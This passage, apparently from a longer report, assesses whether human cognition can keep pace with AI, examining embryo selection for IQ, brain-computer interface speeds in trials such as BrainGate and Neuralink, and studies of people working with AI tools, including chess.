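*E*(*n*) is how many standard deviations above the average the best of *n* random draws from a bell curve lies. It is 1.54 for 10 embryos. The accuracy, *r*, is the score's correlation with intelligence, estimated from differences between siblings. The spread, *s*, is how much siblings' IQs would vary if genes alone determined them. Siblings have half the genetic variance of the whole population, so *s* is 15/√2, or about 10.6 points.

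The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a post by the geneticist Sasha Gusev, takes its accuracy figures from research on siblings. The best possible score of this type would explain 14% of the variation in IQ, which corresponds to an *r* of about 0.37. The expected gain from 10 embryos is then

1.54 × 0.37 × 10.6 ≈ 6 points.

The score available when Gusev wrote explained only 4.9%, for a gain of 3.6 points. He notes that a person's results differ by an average of 8 points when they retake the same test 30 days later.

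Herasight, a company that sells embryo tests, now claims better accuracy. Its score had a correlation of 0.36 with a short reasoning test among siblings, and about 0.45 with general ability after a correction for the imprecision of the tests. The gains would be:

| Accuracy of the score | 5 embryos | 10 embryos | 20 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 (earlier published score) | 2.7 points | 3.6 points | 4.4 points |
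| 0.36 (Herasight, uncorrected) | 4.4 points | 5.9 points | 7.1 points |
| 0.37 (Gusev's upper limit) | 4.6 points | 6.0 points | 7.3 points |
| 0.45 (Herasight, corrected) | 5.6 points | 7.3 points | 8.9 points |

The correction is reasonable, since a test that takes a few minutes will miss some real differences in ability. But Herasight's uncorrected figure almost equals Gusev's limit for a perfect score. Either the company has come close to the best possible result or the limit was too low. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because the company has kept the details of its method secret.

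The marketing makes stronger claims than the research does. RiotIQ's *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability*, a forum post about the study, says that customers who choose the smartest embryo are generally also choosing a child with better mental health and a more prestigious occupation. The occupational result held in comparisons between siblings, but most of the mental-health results came from comparing children in different families, where upbringing may explain part of the difference.

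Comparisons across the whole population can also make polygenic scores look more useful for choosing an embryo than they are. In *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'*, people with scores three standard deviations above average did one to two standard deviations better in cognitive and educational outcomes. But only about one person in 740 scores that high, and a couple can choose only among the embryos they have.

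Not every embryo leads to a birth, either. *PEStimate* presents a calculator for disease risk and reports that earlier models overstated the benefits of selection because they ignored this. If only five of ten embryos could lead to a birth, parents would effectively be choosing among five, and the gain at Gusev's upper limit would fall from 6 points to 4.6.

Companies and researchers also disagree about whether embryo screening is ready for use. Herasight's *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* says it is, based on the company's scores for 17 diseases. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, a 2026 study of breast cancer scores, found mostly modest differences between embryos and advised against routine use on its own. Neither study tested scores for intelligence. Nobody has measured the adult intelligence of people whose parents chose them this way.

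### Gene editing

Gene editing could in principle achieve more than selection, because it isn't limited to the variants the parents carry. But an editor would have to change many variants in the same embryo, because even the strongest single variant in Kong and colleagues' data explained only 0.10% of the variation in education. Many variants in a polygenic score are also just markers that tend to be inherited with the variants that matter, so changing them would have no effect.

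Herasight spokesman Jonathan Anomaly says in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away". There is no measured gain from such editing to put into a forecast.

### The twenty-year delay

An embryo selected in late 2026 would be born in 2027 and might start work around 2047, or several years later after a long university education. AI developers went from GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra in seven years, less time than the child would take to get from birth to the end of primary school.

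The effect on the workforce would take longer still. If a tenth of parents chose among embryos and their children each gained 6 IQ points, the average newborn would gain 0.6 points. Assuming working lives of 45 years, the average worker would not see the full gain until the 2090s. If all parents in every generation chose among embryos, and the gain stayed at 6 points, average IQ would rise by about 2 points a decade, slower than the Flynn effect.

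The table compares the different routes. Some have a continuing rate, while others give a gain that people can't simply repeat:

| Route | Size of the change | Delay | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution of brain size | +0.00004 standard deviations per decade | Many thousands of generations | Measured from fossils |
| Selection in Iceland, polygenic score only | −0.04 IQ points per decade | One generation, about 29 years | Calculated from measured DNA and family size |
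| Selection in Iceland, all relevant genes | −0.3 points per decade | About 29 years | Extrapolated |
| Flynn effect | +3 points per decade | Up to 20 years from birth to adulthood | Measured |
| Norwegian reversal | −2 points per decade | Up to 20 years | Measured |
| One more year of school | +1 to +5 points, once | One year, plus the time until the student starts work | Measured, but disputed for higher education |
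| Stimulants | Up to about +0.2 standard deviations on average, temporarily | Hours | Measured |
| Working-memory training | No reliable gain in intelligence | Weeks | Measured |
| Choosing among 10 embryos | +4 to +7 points, once per generation | At least 20 years | Projected from sibling data |
| Editing many genes | Unknown | At least 20 years after the method works | Speculative |

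## Whether brain-computer interfaces could narrow the gap

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity to control a computer, or stimulates the brain to send information in. It avoids the twenty-year delay of genetic changes because a surgeon can implant it in an adult, who may be using it within weeks. An implant could help people keep up with AI if their fingers and mouths are what slow them down, but if the brain itself sets the limit, the implant will be about as fast as a good keyboard.

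The people in the implant trials described below are paralysed or can no longer speak clearly. For them, an implant that approaches the speed of ordinary typing is a large improvement. None of these trials tried to make a healthy person faster than normal.

### From electrode to sentence

A speech implant turns attempted speech into text in five steps:

1. Recording: a surgeon places tiny electrodes in the precentral gyrus, a strip of the brain that controls movement, including that of the lips, tongue and larynx. When a nearby neuron fires, the electrode picks up a brief change in voltage called a spike.
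2. Counting: software counts the spikes on each electrode in short windows. With 256 electrodes and windows of 20 milliseconds, this produces 50 lists of 256 numbers every second.
3. Decoding: a neural network converts the lists into probabilities for phonemes, the roughly 40 sounds that make up English words. Researchers train it on recordings of the user trying to say known sentences.
4. Correction: a language model combines the phonemes into words and favours sentences that people are likely to say.
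5. Output: the computer shows the sentence on a screen or reads it aloud.

The neurosurgeon Matthew Willsey compares this to dictating a message to a phone, except that the software analyses neural activity instead of sound (News India Times' *She lost her voice*). When someone tries to say "p", their brain produces the signal for the sound even if their lips never make it.

The correction step multiplies two probabilities:

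*P*(sentence | signals) ∝ *P*(signals | sentence) × *P*(sentence).

Suppose the signals slightly favour "I ate a ripe bear" over "I ate a ripe pear", by 60 to 40. If the language model assigns "pear" a probability 50 times as high as "bear" in that sentence, the combined odds are about 33 to 1 in favour of "pear". The software gets the right word even though the decoder got the sound wrong, but some of the text then comes from the language model and not from the user's brain.

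Implants that control a cursor or keyboard work similarly, but their decoders estimate intended hand or finger movements. In both cases the user has to attempt or imagine a movement, and current implants don't read finished thoughts.

Decoders are improving with more data, much as language models have. *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* (2025) describes a network trained on 2,000 hours of recordings from more than 30 monkeys and people, which improved results on eight tasks. Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, announced in October 2026 that it had trained decoders on 50,000 hours. Other researchers are trying to replace the separate decoding steps with a single network. Roth's *Efficient end-to-end brain-to-text decoding* (2026) reports a network that got 10.33% of words wrong on a public benchmark, compared with 11.06% for the previous best single network of this kind.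 These are all software improvements, so users don't need another operation to get them.

### Scoring a cursor in bits

Researchers often test cursor control with a grid of targets. The computer highlights one, and the user has to move the cursor there and select it. The usual score is the achieved bit rate:

*B* = log₂(*N* − 1) × max(*C* − *W*, 0)/*t*.

*N* is the number of targets, *C* the number of correct selections, *W* the number of wrong ones and *t* the time in seconds. The formula subtracts 1 from *N* because one key on a keyboard would have to be "delete". It subtracts wrong selections from correct ones because the user would have to use a selection to undo each mistake.

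If a user makes 50 correct selections and 5 wrong ones in a minute on a grid of 36 targets, the score is

log₂(35) × 45/60 ≈ 3.8 bits per second.

On a grid of 900 smaller targets, the same record would score about 7.4 bits per second. The achieved bit rate therefore measures how quickly and precisely someone can hit targets chosen for them. It treats every target as equally likely, which is reasonable for a random grid but not for English text.

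The measured rate depends heavily on the method. Someone who types 110 characters a minute without mistakes on a 30-key layout scores 8.9 bits per second by this formula. Zheng and Meister's method for the typist counts one bit per character, which gives the same person 1.8 bits per second. Companies usually report cursor control in bits and speech in words per minute, so comparing the two requires some care.

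### Two years with a speech implant

The longest test of a speech implant in daily life involved Casey Harrell, a 47-year-old man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. He is in BrainGate2, an academic clinical trial. According to UC Davis Health's *Brain-computer interface enables independent, accurate communication for man living with ALS*, a surgeon implanted four arrays with 256 electrodes in 2023. Harrell then used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years.

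He communicated 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute, as Nature Asia's *Neuroscience* (2026) reports in its summary of the paper in *Nature Medicine*. By the typist's method, that is

56/60 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character ≈ 4.7 bits/s.

This is slightly faster than the average of 51 words a minute among the Finnish study's typists, and a little under half the speed of an advanced typist. Harrell rated 92% of the sentences as at least mostly correct. In structured tests with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the system got more than 99% of words right. Harrell was the only participant, though, and his carers needed some training to run the equipment.

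At 56 words a minute, his almost 2 million words would take about 600 hours, or 16% of the hours he used the system. For the rest, he was presumably moving the cursor, reading, listening to other people or thinking about what to say. Speech speed matters a great deal to him in conversation, but even instant speech would have saved at most about a sixth of his total time on the system.

Harrell describes his routine in *Living life through a brain-computer interface* (Harrell and Card), which he wrote partly with the implant. Each morning his wife cleans the metal pedestals that stick out of his head and plugs in the cables, and he spends about five minutes on calibration exercises. He then works part-time as a consultant and can do what other computer users do, "just slower". He would like the system to be portable and wireless, and to turn his brain signals into a voice without producing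 text first.

### Other trials in 2026

In March 2026, another BrainGate team reported that two people with paralysis could type by trying to move their fingers as if on an ordinary keyboard. The faster typist, who had a spinal cord injury, reached 22 words a minute with 1.6% of words wrong, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. The paper, *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026), adds that the decoder needed as few as 30 calibration sentences. The decoder used a simple language model that predicts each word from the previous four.

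Neuralink has more participants but publishes less about them. It had 21 worldwide at the end of January 2026, according to Tesla Mag (2026), a French website that compiled the company's announcements. Neuralink says able-bodied people average 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse. Several participants reached that range with their implants, and one exceeded 10 in his first week. Participants also typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements.

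The first figures from Neuralink's speech trial, VOICE, came out on 28 October. One participant reached 75 words a minute within a week, with 5.8% of words wrong, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), a Chinese news report. The company plans to include about six people and is aiming for 140 words a minute. Neuralink had not published a peer-reviewed paper or said what task the participant performed, so the result is weaker evidence than Harrell's two years of daily use.

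The table converts the speeds by the typist's method and ignores mistakes:

| System or activity | Words a minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| BrainGate handwriting implant (earlier study) | 18 | 1.5 |
| BrainGate finger typing, faster participant | 22 | 1.8 |
| Neuralink finger typing, best result | 40 | 3.3 |
| Average typist | 51 | 4.3 |
| Harrell's speech implant | 56 | 4.7 |
| Neuralink speech trial, one participant | 75 | 6.3 |
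| Advanced typist | 120 | 10 |
| Neuralink's target for speech | 140 | 11.7 |
| Recommended pace for a spoken presentation | 160 | 13.3 |

Accuracy has improved more than speed. An earlier speech implant from the University of California, San Francisco, had already reached 78 words a minute, but it got a quarter of the words wrong. The comparison is loose because the participants and electrodes differed, but it doesn't suggest that implants will soon outpace ordinary speech.

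Researchers at the Neuroscience 2026 meeting in Washington in November mostly presented results on making implants more natural and convenient. Johnson's *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* describes a 58-year-old trained singer who lost her voice to ALS and then sang a musical scale through an implant. Infosalus' *Avances en interfaces cerebro-computadora para pacientes con parálisis* (2026) reports that a completely locked-in person had communicated independently for more than a year. Another team presented a portable system that decodes brain activity into text on an iPhone.

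### Paradromics' 200 bits per second

Paradromics advertises a rate of more than 200 bits per second for its Connexus implant, which would be more than 20 times Zheng and Meister's estimate for a whole person. But the company measured this rate in sheep that were listening to sounds, and its chief executive, Matt Angle, accepts that human thought is slow.

In *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second in a high-density intracortical brain-computer interface*, Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues (2025) played rapid sequences of pure tones to two sheep and recorded from 421 electrodes in the auditory cortex, the part of the brain that processes sound. A neural network tried to identify each tone from the activity 10 to 60 milliseconds after the tone began. The researchers then calculated the mutual information between the tones played and the tones identified, which is the number of bits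 the recording revealed about the sequence. The averages were 201.9 and 230.1 bits per second.

The rate was highest when each tone lasted about 10 milliseconds. At 100 tones a second, 200 bits per second is 2 bits per tone, enough to tell four equally likely tones apart. The researchers chose the tones, and the sheep's auditory cortex responded automatically, as it would to any sound.

The experiment therefore measured how much information the implant can record. Measuring the rate of deliberate communication would require the sheep to choose a message and send it. In Zheng and Meister's terms, the electrodes recorded the fast sensory stream before the brain reduces it to the few bits that guide behaviour. The measured rate isn't particularly high for a sensory area, at about half a bit per second for each electrode, compared with about 10 bits per second for a single neuron.

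Paradromics' *Think Fast* nevertheless calls the result 10 to 20 times higher than the rates in BrainGate's or Neuralink's human trials. Those rates include the time a person needs to see a target, choose it and try to move, so buyers can learn little from the comparison about how fast they could communicate. Paradromics cautions elsewhere that performance on the benchmark can't be expected to carry over directly to other uses.

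The benchmark is still useful for engineers. An implant that can record only 1 bit per second will limit its user, while spare capacity can make an implant faster to respond and less prone to mistakes. According to *SONIC*, the preprint that introduced the test, the implant still transferred more than 100 bits per second when the total delay was only 11 milliseconds. The amount of information transferred also kept increasing as the researchers included more electrodes, with no sign of levelling off at 420.

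Human results from the same implant have begun to appear. Paradromics (2026) announced in September that its first participant, a 68-year-old woman with a motor neuron disease, had answered open-ended questions in her own words and talked to her grandchildren on the phone. How fast she and later participants can communicate will be much better evidence than the sheep results.

### Sending signals into the brain

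Keeping up with AI would also require people to take in information faster. Cochlear implants are the most successful devices for sending information into the nervous system. A processor splits sound into frequency bands, and up to about two dozen electrodes in the inner ear stimulate the auditory nerve. More than a million people have received one, and many can follow a conversation. Their hearing is usually still worse than normal, however, and they take in speech no faster than someone says it.

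Restoring vision has been harder. An electrode in the visual system typically produces a phosphene, a small spot of light, and a hundred of these make a very coarse picture. Zheng and Meister wrote in 2024 that, after decades of work, everyone with a retinal implant was still legally blind and the main companies had gone out of business. A newer chip called PRIMA has since done better. In a trial published in October 2025, 26 of the 32 people tested after a year could read noticeably smaller letters than before. Neuralink is developing a vision implant called Blindsight, but by the end of October 2026 it had not announced a date for a human trial.

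Stimulation can also convey touch. In 2021, Flesher and colleagues reported on a paralysed man who controlled a robotic arm through an implant. He did grasping tasks about twice as fast when the implant also gave him simple sensations from the robot's fingers at the moment he needed them.

Brain-computer interfaces are not close to installing knowledge. Learning chemistry changes a huge number of synapses. Stimulation makes neurons fire, but it doesn't set the strength of chosen synapses. If learning a subject changed 1% of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses, and each of 3,000 electrodes could adjust one synapse a second, making the changes would take more than ten years. An engineer would first have to know which synapses to change.

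Two copies of an AI model can pool what they learn because each weight has the same place and function in both. No two brains are wired alike, so the pattern of activity that represents "acid" in one person's brain can't simply be copied into another's. In 2018, Hampson and colleagues improved epilepsy patients' memory by about a third by stimulating the hippocampus with patterns recorded when the same patients had successfully remembered something. The stimulation helped them retain pictures they had just seen, but it didn't give them memories of pictures they hadn't seen.

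An implant could send text into the visual system, but the user would still have to read it at the usual speed and with the usual lapses of attention.

### Recorded neurons and computing power

The number of electrodes in implants has grown slowly compared with computing power. In 2011, the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording reviewed experiments published since the 1950s and found that the number of neurons researchers could record at the same time had doubled about every 7.4 years. Later data suggest a slightly shorter doubling time of around six years for electrodes. Microscopes that detect active neurons by their light have progressed much faster in animals, but they generally require genetically modified neurons and a window in the skull.

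| Quantity | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded at once, 2011 estimate | 7.4 years | 10% |
| Neurons recorded at once, later estimate | about 6 years | 12% |
| Compute for the largest AI training runs | 5 to 6 months | 300% to 400% |

Going from 1,000 recorded neurons to a million would take about 74 years at the rate Stevenson and Kording found, and recording every neuron in the brain would take nearly 200. Companies may beat this trend. Neuralink plans to go from 1,000 electrodes to 3,000, which would take almost 12 years at the historical rate, and Paradromics believes it could fit about ten times as many electrodes into the same area before they start picking up the same signals.

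More electrodes don't necessarily make the user faster. In Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, many of the thin threads that carry the electrodes slipped out of place after surgery. He still scored 9.51 bits per second on day 133 with only about 15% of the electrodes working, according to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*. That was about as fast as an able-bodied person using a mouse.

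Cursor control has a similar history. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that three participants in a 2017 Stanford study reached 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second. Going from 3.7 to about 10 by January 2026 implies a doubling roughly every six years. Nearly all of the increase had happened by July 2024, when Neuralink reported Arbaugh's 9.51. More people reached that range over the next 18 months, but in January 2026 Neuralink reported only a rate of "more than 10". Musk predicted in 2024 that the company would exceed the world record by orders of magnitude in the coming years. There is still time for that, but so far progress seems to have slowed after the device caught up with the mouse.

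### The case that bandwidth is the problem

Musk has long argued that people will need a faster connection to keep up with AI. Zheng and Meister quote him as saying "we have a bandwidth problem" and that communicating with one's fingers is too slow. On 30 October 2026 he wrote that the output of Neuralink's implant would "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years" (El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026)). Tesla Mag points out that Neuralink has published no figure or date to support the forecast.

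Merge Labs, a research company, has a similar goal. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded it in a personal capacity, and OpenAI has invested in it. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes the company's mission as bridging biological and artificial intelligence, with devices that combine biology, hardware and AI to connect to the brain "at much higher bandwidth". Like Neuralink, Merge Labs needs investors to believe that people have more to communicate than they can currently express.

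Everyday experience gives this view some support. People often feel that they know what they want to say long before they have finished saying it. Describing a face to a police artist can take an hour, although the witness recognises it instantly. A designer with a clear mental picture of a chair has to describe or draw it before anyone else can see it. If an implant could record the picture directly, the designer could skip that slow step.

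People could think about any one of a thousand things in the next second, so they feel as though they have all of those thoughts at once, but they have them one after another. Zheng and Meister call this feeling the "Musk illusion". Mental pictures also usually contain much less detail than people suppose. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second through any implant, and they suggest that he use a telephone instead. Their best evidence is that people are just as slow at tasks that involve little movement, such as inspecting a Rubik's cube or memorising cards.

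Angle adds a calculation about the body. If 14 groups of joints can each take 10 positions and change them 10 times a second, describing a person's posture takes

14 × log₂(10) × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second.

The body can therefore express far more than 10 bits per second. If people had that much to send, they could in principle have learned to send it with their limbs. Angle concludes that thinking is the slow part, and jokes that a 100-bit-per-second modem from 1959 could transmit everything a person wants to do.

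Angle defends fast implants by arguing that communication isn't their only purpose. Someone who controls a robotic arm wants to feel that the arm is theirs, and someone who has lost their sight wants to see their children's faces, not hear a description of them. He also explains that an implant may have to record data quickly even to pick up a slow message, just as a camera needs many more pixels to read a number plate than the few dozen bits the plate holds. These are good reasons to build better implants for patients, but they don't support the claim that implants would help people keep pace with AI.

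Bostrom makes a more general argument against this claim in *Superintelligence*. The eyes already deliver information much faster than anyone can make sense of it, so sending in more data would do little to speed up thinking or learning unless the brain also got better at interpreting it. A person can also use nearly all the same software through a screen, without the risk of brain surgery.

### Could the brain learn to go faster?

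The strongest reply to Zheng and Meister is Jiang's point that their evidence comes from people who use their bodies. Even current implants decode attempts to speak or move a hand, so their timing still depends on the motor system. The typing paper describes speed as something the user regulates, as one would expect if the implant follows movements the user already knows how to make. An implant in a region that handles plans or meanings might pick up a faster signal, although nobody has shown that one exists.

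Another reply is that shared representations could let people convey more with fewer bits. When two people know each other well, a single word can convey what a stranger would need a paragraph to understand. An AI system trained on years of someone's brain activity and work might need very few bits to work out what they want. Neuralink has already built a simple version for a VOICE participant. He imagines saying "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and an AI agent carries it out on his computer. Each bit conveys more, but the person still sends them slowly. Someone with a good keyboard and the same agent would get almost the same benefit.

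The most speculative reply is that a child who grew up with an implant might learn to use it in ways no adult could. Babies learn to interpret signals from their eyes and ears without instructions, and deaf children who receive cochlear implants early usually learn spoken language better than those who receive them late. Yet even children who have heard through a digital device since infancy learn to understand speech at about the normal speed. Bostrom considers whether a brain could gradually learn to work with a permanent implant, but doubts that much would be gained. If the limit comes from the brain handling one deliberate task at a time, it is unclear why a new input would remove it.

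Even a clearly successful implant might not narrow the gap for long. In the earlier example, a model wrote about 37 times as fast as an advanced typist. An implant that raised a person's rate to 50 bits per second would reduce the ratio to 7.5, but a chip that let the model write five times as fast would restore it. The person would need further increases to keep up, and none of the replies includes an explanation of how their rate would keep growing after the first one.

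### An experiment that could decide it

A good test would involve people who can speak and type normally, so that each person's results with the implant could be compared with their own speech and typing. Each volunteer would see a randomly chosen message, wait for it to disappear from the screen, and then send it by speech, by keyboard and through the implant. Without the delay, the decoder could read the brain's response to the message on the screen, as Paradromics did with the tones. Researchers would then calculate the mutual information between the assigned messages and those received. They would also have to use the same language model with all three methods, or with none.

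The implant would need electrodes in several areas outside the motor cortex and enough capacity to transfer at least a few hundred bits per second. The volunteers would need months or years of practice, since typists take a long time to become fast. If their rates levelled off near the rate of speech while the hardware had plenty of spare capacity, Zheng and Meister would be right. A sustained rate of 100 bits per second would be strong evidence for Musk's view. To test transfer into the brain, researchers could compare reading a text with receiving it by stimulation, using questions that require understanding it.

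Nobody can run the full experiment now, because it would mean operating on healthy people without a medical reason. A partial version is possible with volunteers like the BrainGate typist with a spinal cord injury, who can still speak. Non-surgical recording is safer but less precise. Meta trained a system on about 22,000 sentences from nine volunteers, who each typed for ten hours in a magnetoencephalography scanner, which detects the brain's magnetic fields. Because the volunteers were typing, the experiment could show how well the system decoded their brain activity, but not whether they could write faster without using their fingers.

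### Surgery, durability and approval

The operation to insert the Connexus implant took four hours. Any brain surgery carries risks of bleeding and infection. Someone who can't speak may reasonably accept those risks, and Harrell writes that people with ALS calculate risk differently. A healthy office worker would take the same risks to do what they can already do with a keyboard, so the benefit would have to be much larger to justify the surgery.

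An implant also has to last. Neuralink changed its procedure after Arbaugh's threads slipped. It says that the signal was better in 18 of the next 20 participants and that the device has caused no serious adverse events. Paradromics reports more than four years of stable recordings from an earlier array in sheep, and Harrell's system stayed accurate for nearly two years. These results are encouraging, but a 25-year-old who wanted an implant for a whole career would need it to work for 40 years or to have it replaced several times. Getting better electrodes also means another operation, whereas an AI company can replace its model in a few months.

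Approval will take years as well. Scientific American reported in March 2026 that China had recently approved the first invasive BCI for people with a form of partial paralysis, but that the US Food and Drug Administration had not approved any for people with paralysis. Neuralink's speech study mainly counts harmful events in the 12 months after surgery, with speech performance as a secondary measure. A larger trial would normally have to follow before the company could sell the device, and selling it to healthy people would raise new questions about acceptable risk. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Neuralink Plans Speech Trial, Nonmedical Brain Implant* (2025) reports that Neuralink hopes to put an implant into a healthy person by 2030.

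The number of users is growing quickly from a very low base. Neuralink had 12 participants in September 2025 and 21 in January 2026, according to a Reuters report reproduced by Human Progress. Seven of them had surgery at one London hospital between October and December (UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*). If the total doubled every year from January 2026, it would reach a million in the summer of 2041.

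## People using the same digital tools

Anyone with an internet connection can use a search engine, a code interpreter or a recent language model without an implant. The main objection to the claim is therefore that an AI system should be compared with a person who has the same tools, including AI.

The objection seems logical because someone with access to a model can always copy its answer. They should therefore never do worse than the model alone, and they should do better whenever they have something to add. People using AI tools would then automatically keep up with AI capability.

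A person who copies every answer from an AI model can match its performance, but this doesn't show that human cognition is keeping pace with AI. People also don't reliably know when to copy, and in many experiments, people using a model do worse than the model alone.

### Engelbart's writing machine

In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), the engineer Douglas Engelbart argued that anyone who functions well in modern society is already "augmented" by physical tools, language, methods and training. His edited version, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), defines augmentation as increasing a person's ability to approach, understand and solve a complex problem. He wanted engineers to improve the whole system of a trained person and their tools, and he saw computers as the next addition to it.

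Engelbart's main example is an imaginary typewriter with a pen-like reader that copies passages from old drafts, which we would now call copy and paste. It saves typing, but he expected larger effects on how people work, because improving one basic skill could change everything a person builds on it. A writer could put down thoughts in any order, rearrange them and keep track of a more complicated argument.

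Engelbart also distinguished between processes that people carry out in their heads, processes that machines carry out without human intervention, and composites of the two. Writing a long memo with pencil and paper is a composite. His argument that tools improve people works best for composites, because the person still does part of the thinking. If an AI agent plans, writes and sends the memo, a better agent will produce a better memo, but the person's part may not change.

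### Otto's notebook

In their 1998 paper "The Extended Mind", the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that a tool can be part of a person's mind. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. They argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked.

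In "The Extended Mind", Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that only some notebooks count as part of their owner's mind. Their example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who looks up a museum's address in his notebook. He always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically, and he wrote the address down because he had accepted it at the time. Critics such as Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reply that a tool can help someone think without being part of their thinking.

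A chatbot is not much like Otto's notebook. It often tells users things they never knew, and it can invent facts, so they shouldn't trust it automatically. A model that searches someone's own notes comes closer. But even if Clark and Chalmers are right, their argument is about where a mind ends, not how fast it improves. If a model is part of its user's mind, every new release improves that mind by definition, whether or not the user understands anything new. It would also make no sense to ask whether the model is outpacing the user.

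### Chollet and the intelligence of civilisation

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI tests, applied a similar idea to society in a 2017 essay arguing against an intelligence explosion. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes a summary in which Chollet says that human intelligence is mostly in our civilisation, not our brains, and that "We are our tools". He thinks the current bottleneck is the environment rather than the brain, and that civilisation has long been improving itself.

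Vinding argues in *When Machines Improve Machines* that engineers already depend on programs to design new machines, and that these programs do calculations no person could do. These superhuman abilities have helped produce continued growth, but no sudden explosion.

Chollet complained that believers in an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a superpower with almost supernatural effects. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that worries about superintelligence, answered in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that this describes humans well from a chimpanzee's perspective. A chimpanzee raised in a university library doesn't become a scientist, so a rich environment helps only a brain that can use it.

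Chollet is right that society's abilities have grown much faster than the brain. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) makes the same distinction, using "techne" for the general ability to solve problems with the help of technology and "intelligence" for an individual's cognitive capacity. But society includes its AI systems, so Chollet's argument shows that society can keep pace with AI without showing that individual people will. If agents ran most of the world's laboratories, for example, society would be more capable than ever, even if the people in it contributed very little.

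### Narayanan and Kapoor on the limits of human ability

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that biology doesn't set a fixed limit on what a person can do, because people have always extended their abilities with technology. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They also expect people to remain in control and to spend more and more of their work directing and checking AI.

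In his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan argues that most tasks are unlike chess, where computation limits what people can do and a faster machine therefore wins. He says the limit in writing is intrinsic to the task, and the limit in medical research is missing knowledge, which nobody can get by thinking harder.

AI can't get far ahead of people on tasks where neither has much room to improve. This is a good objection to the claim that AI will outgrow people at every task, but it isn't evidence that people are improving. Missing knowledge also limits AI systems, although many copies of a system could design and analyse experiments faster than people can.

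Narayanan also argues that people adopt technology slowly. He cites figures, apparently from 2024, in which 40% of American adults used generative AI but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours, equivalent to 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week. Use has grown since then, but slow adoption favors AI in this comparison. If people take years to learn a tool that an agent can use immediately, they fall behind the agent in the meantime.

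*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that adoption is slow and that benchmarks don't always measure usefulness, but argues that the two use these points to play down AI's impact.

### Do people and AI do better together?

In the largest review of experiments, people with AI usually did better than people without it but often did worse than the AI system alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published the review in 2024, combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the two working alone.

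Whether the person or the AI system was better alone made a large difference to how well they did together. In one experiment on recognising birds, people got 81% right alone, the AI system 73% and the two together 90%. In another, on fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right alone, the AI system 73% and the two together 69%. People who were good at the task could tell when to overrule the AI system. Teams also did better at creating things, such as text or images, than at making decisions, although only about a tenth of the results involved creation.

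Most of these experiments used systems older than ChatGPT, but later trials with language models have found a similar problem. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only their usual resources, but GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

Untrained users can do even worse. Bean and colleagues (2025) asked 1,298 British adults what might be wrong in medical scenarios. Language models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group. Some left out important symptoms, and others received the right suggestion but didn't pick it. Newer models may ask better questions, but in this trial access to a model didn't give people its ability.

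People and software can work well together if someone divides the job sensibly. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 100,000 women, software gave each scan a risk score. One radiologist read most of the scans, and two read those with the highest scores. Compared with having two radiologists read every scan, this approach found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings.

### The course of human-computer chess

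Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that can beat them. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games a month earlier. The difference between the two players seemed to shrink when both had the same tool.

In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online chess tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines, beating teams that included grandmasters. The amateurs were good at deciding which program to trust and which positions to examine further. In a similar tournament in 2014, teams of people and computers won 53 games and computers playing alone won 42.

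Human help was therefore still useful 17 years after Deep Blue's victory. Chess programs have since become much stronger. Correspondence players can use them and take days over a move, yet nearly all top-level games are drawn. It is hard to tell from these draws whether people still add anything, because perfect play probably also leads to a draw. In fast games, having a person approve each move would clearly be a handicap.

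The history of chess shows that people can still improve a machine's play after it has become better than they are, and that their contribution can later shrink to almost nothing. Other fields may take longer to reach that stage, because chess has fixed rules and an undisputed winner.

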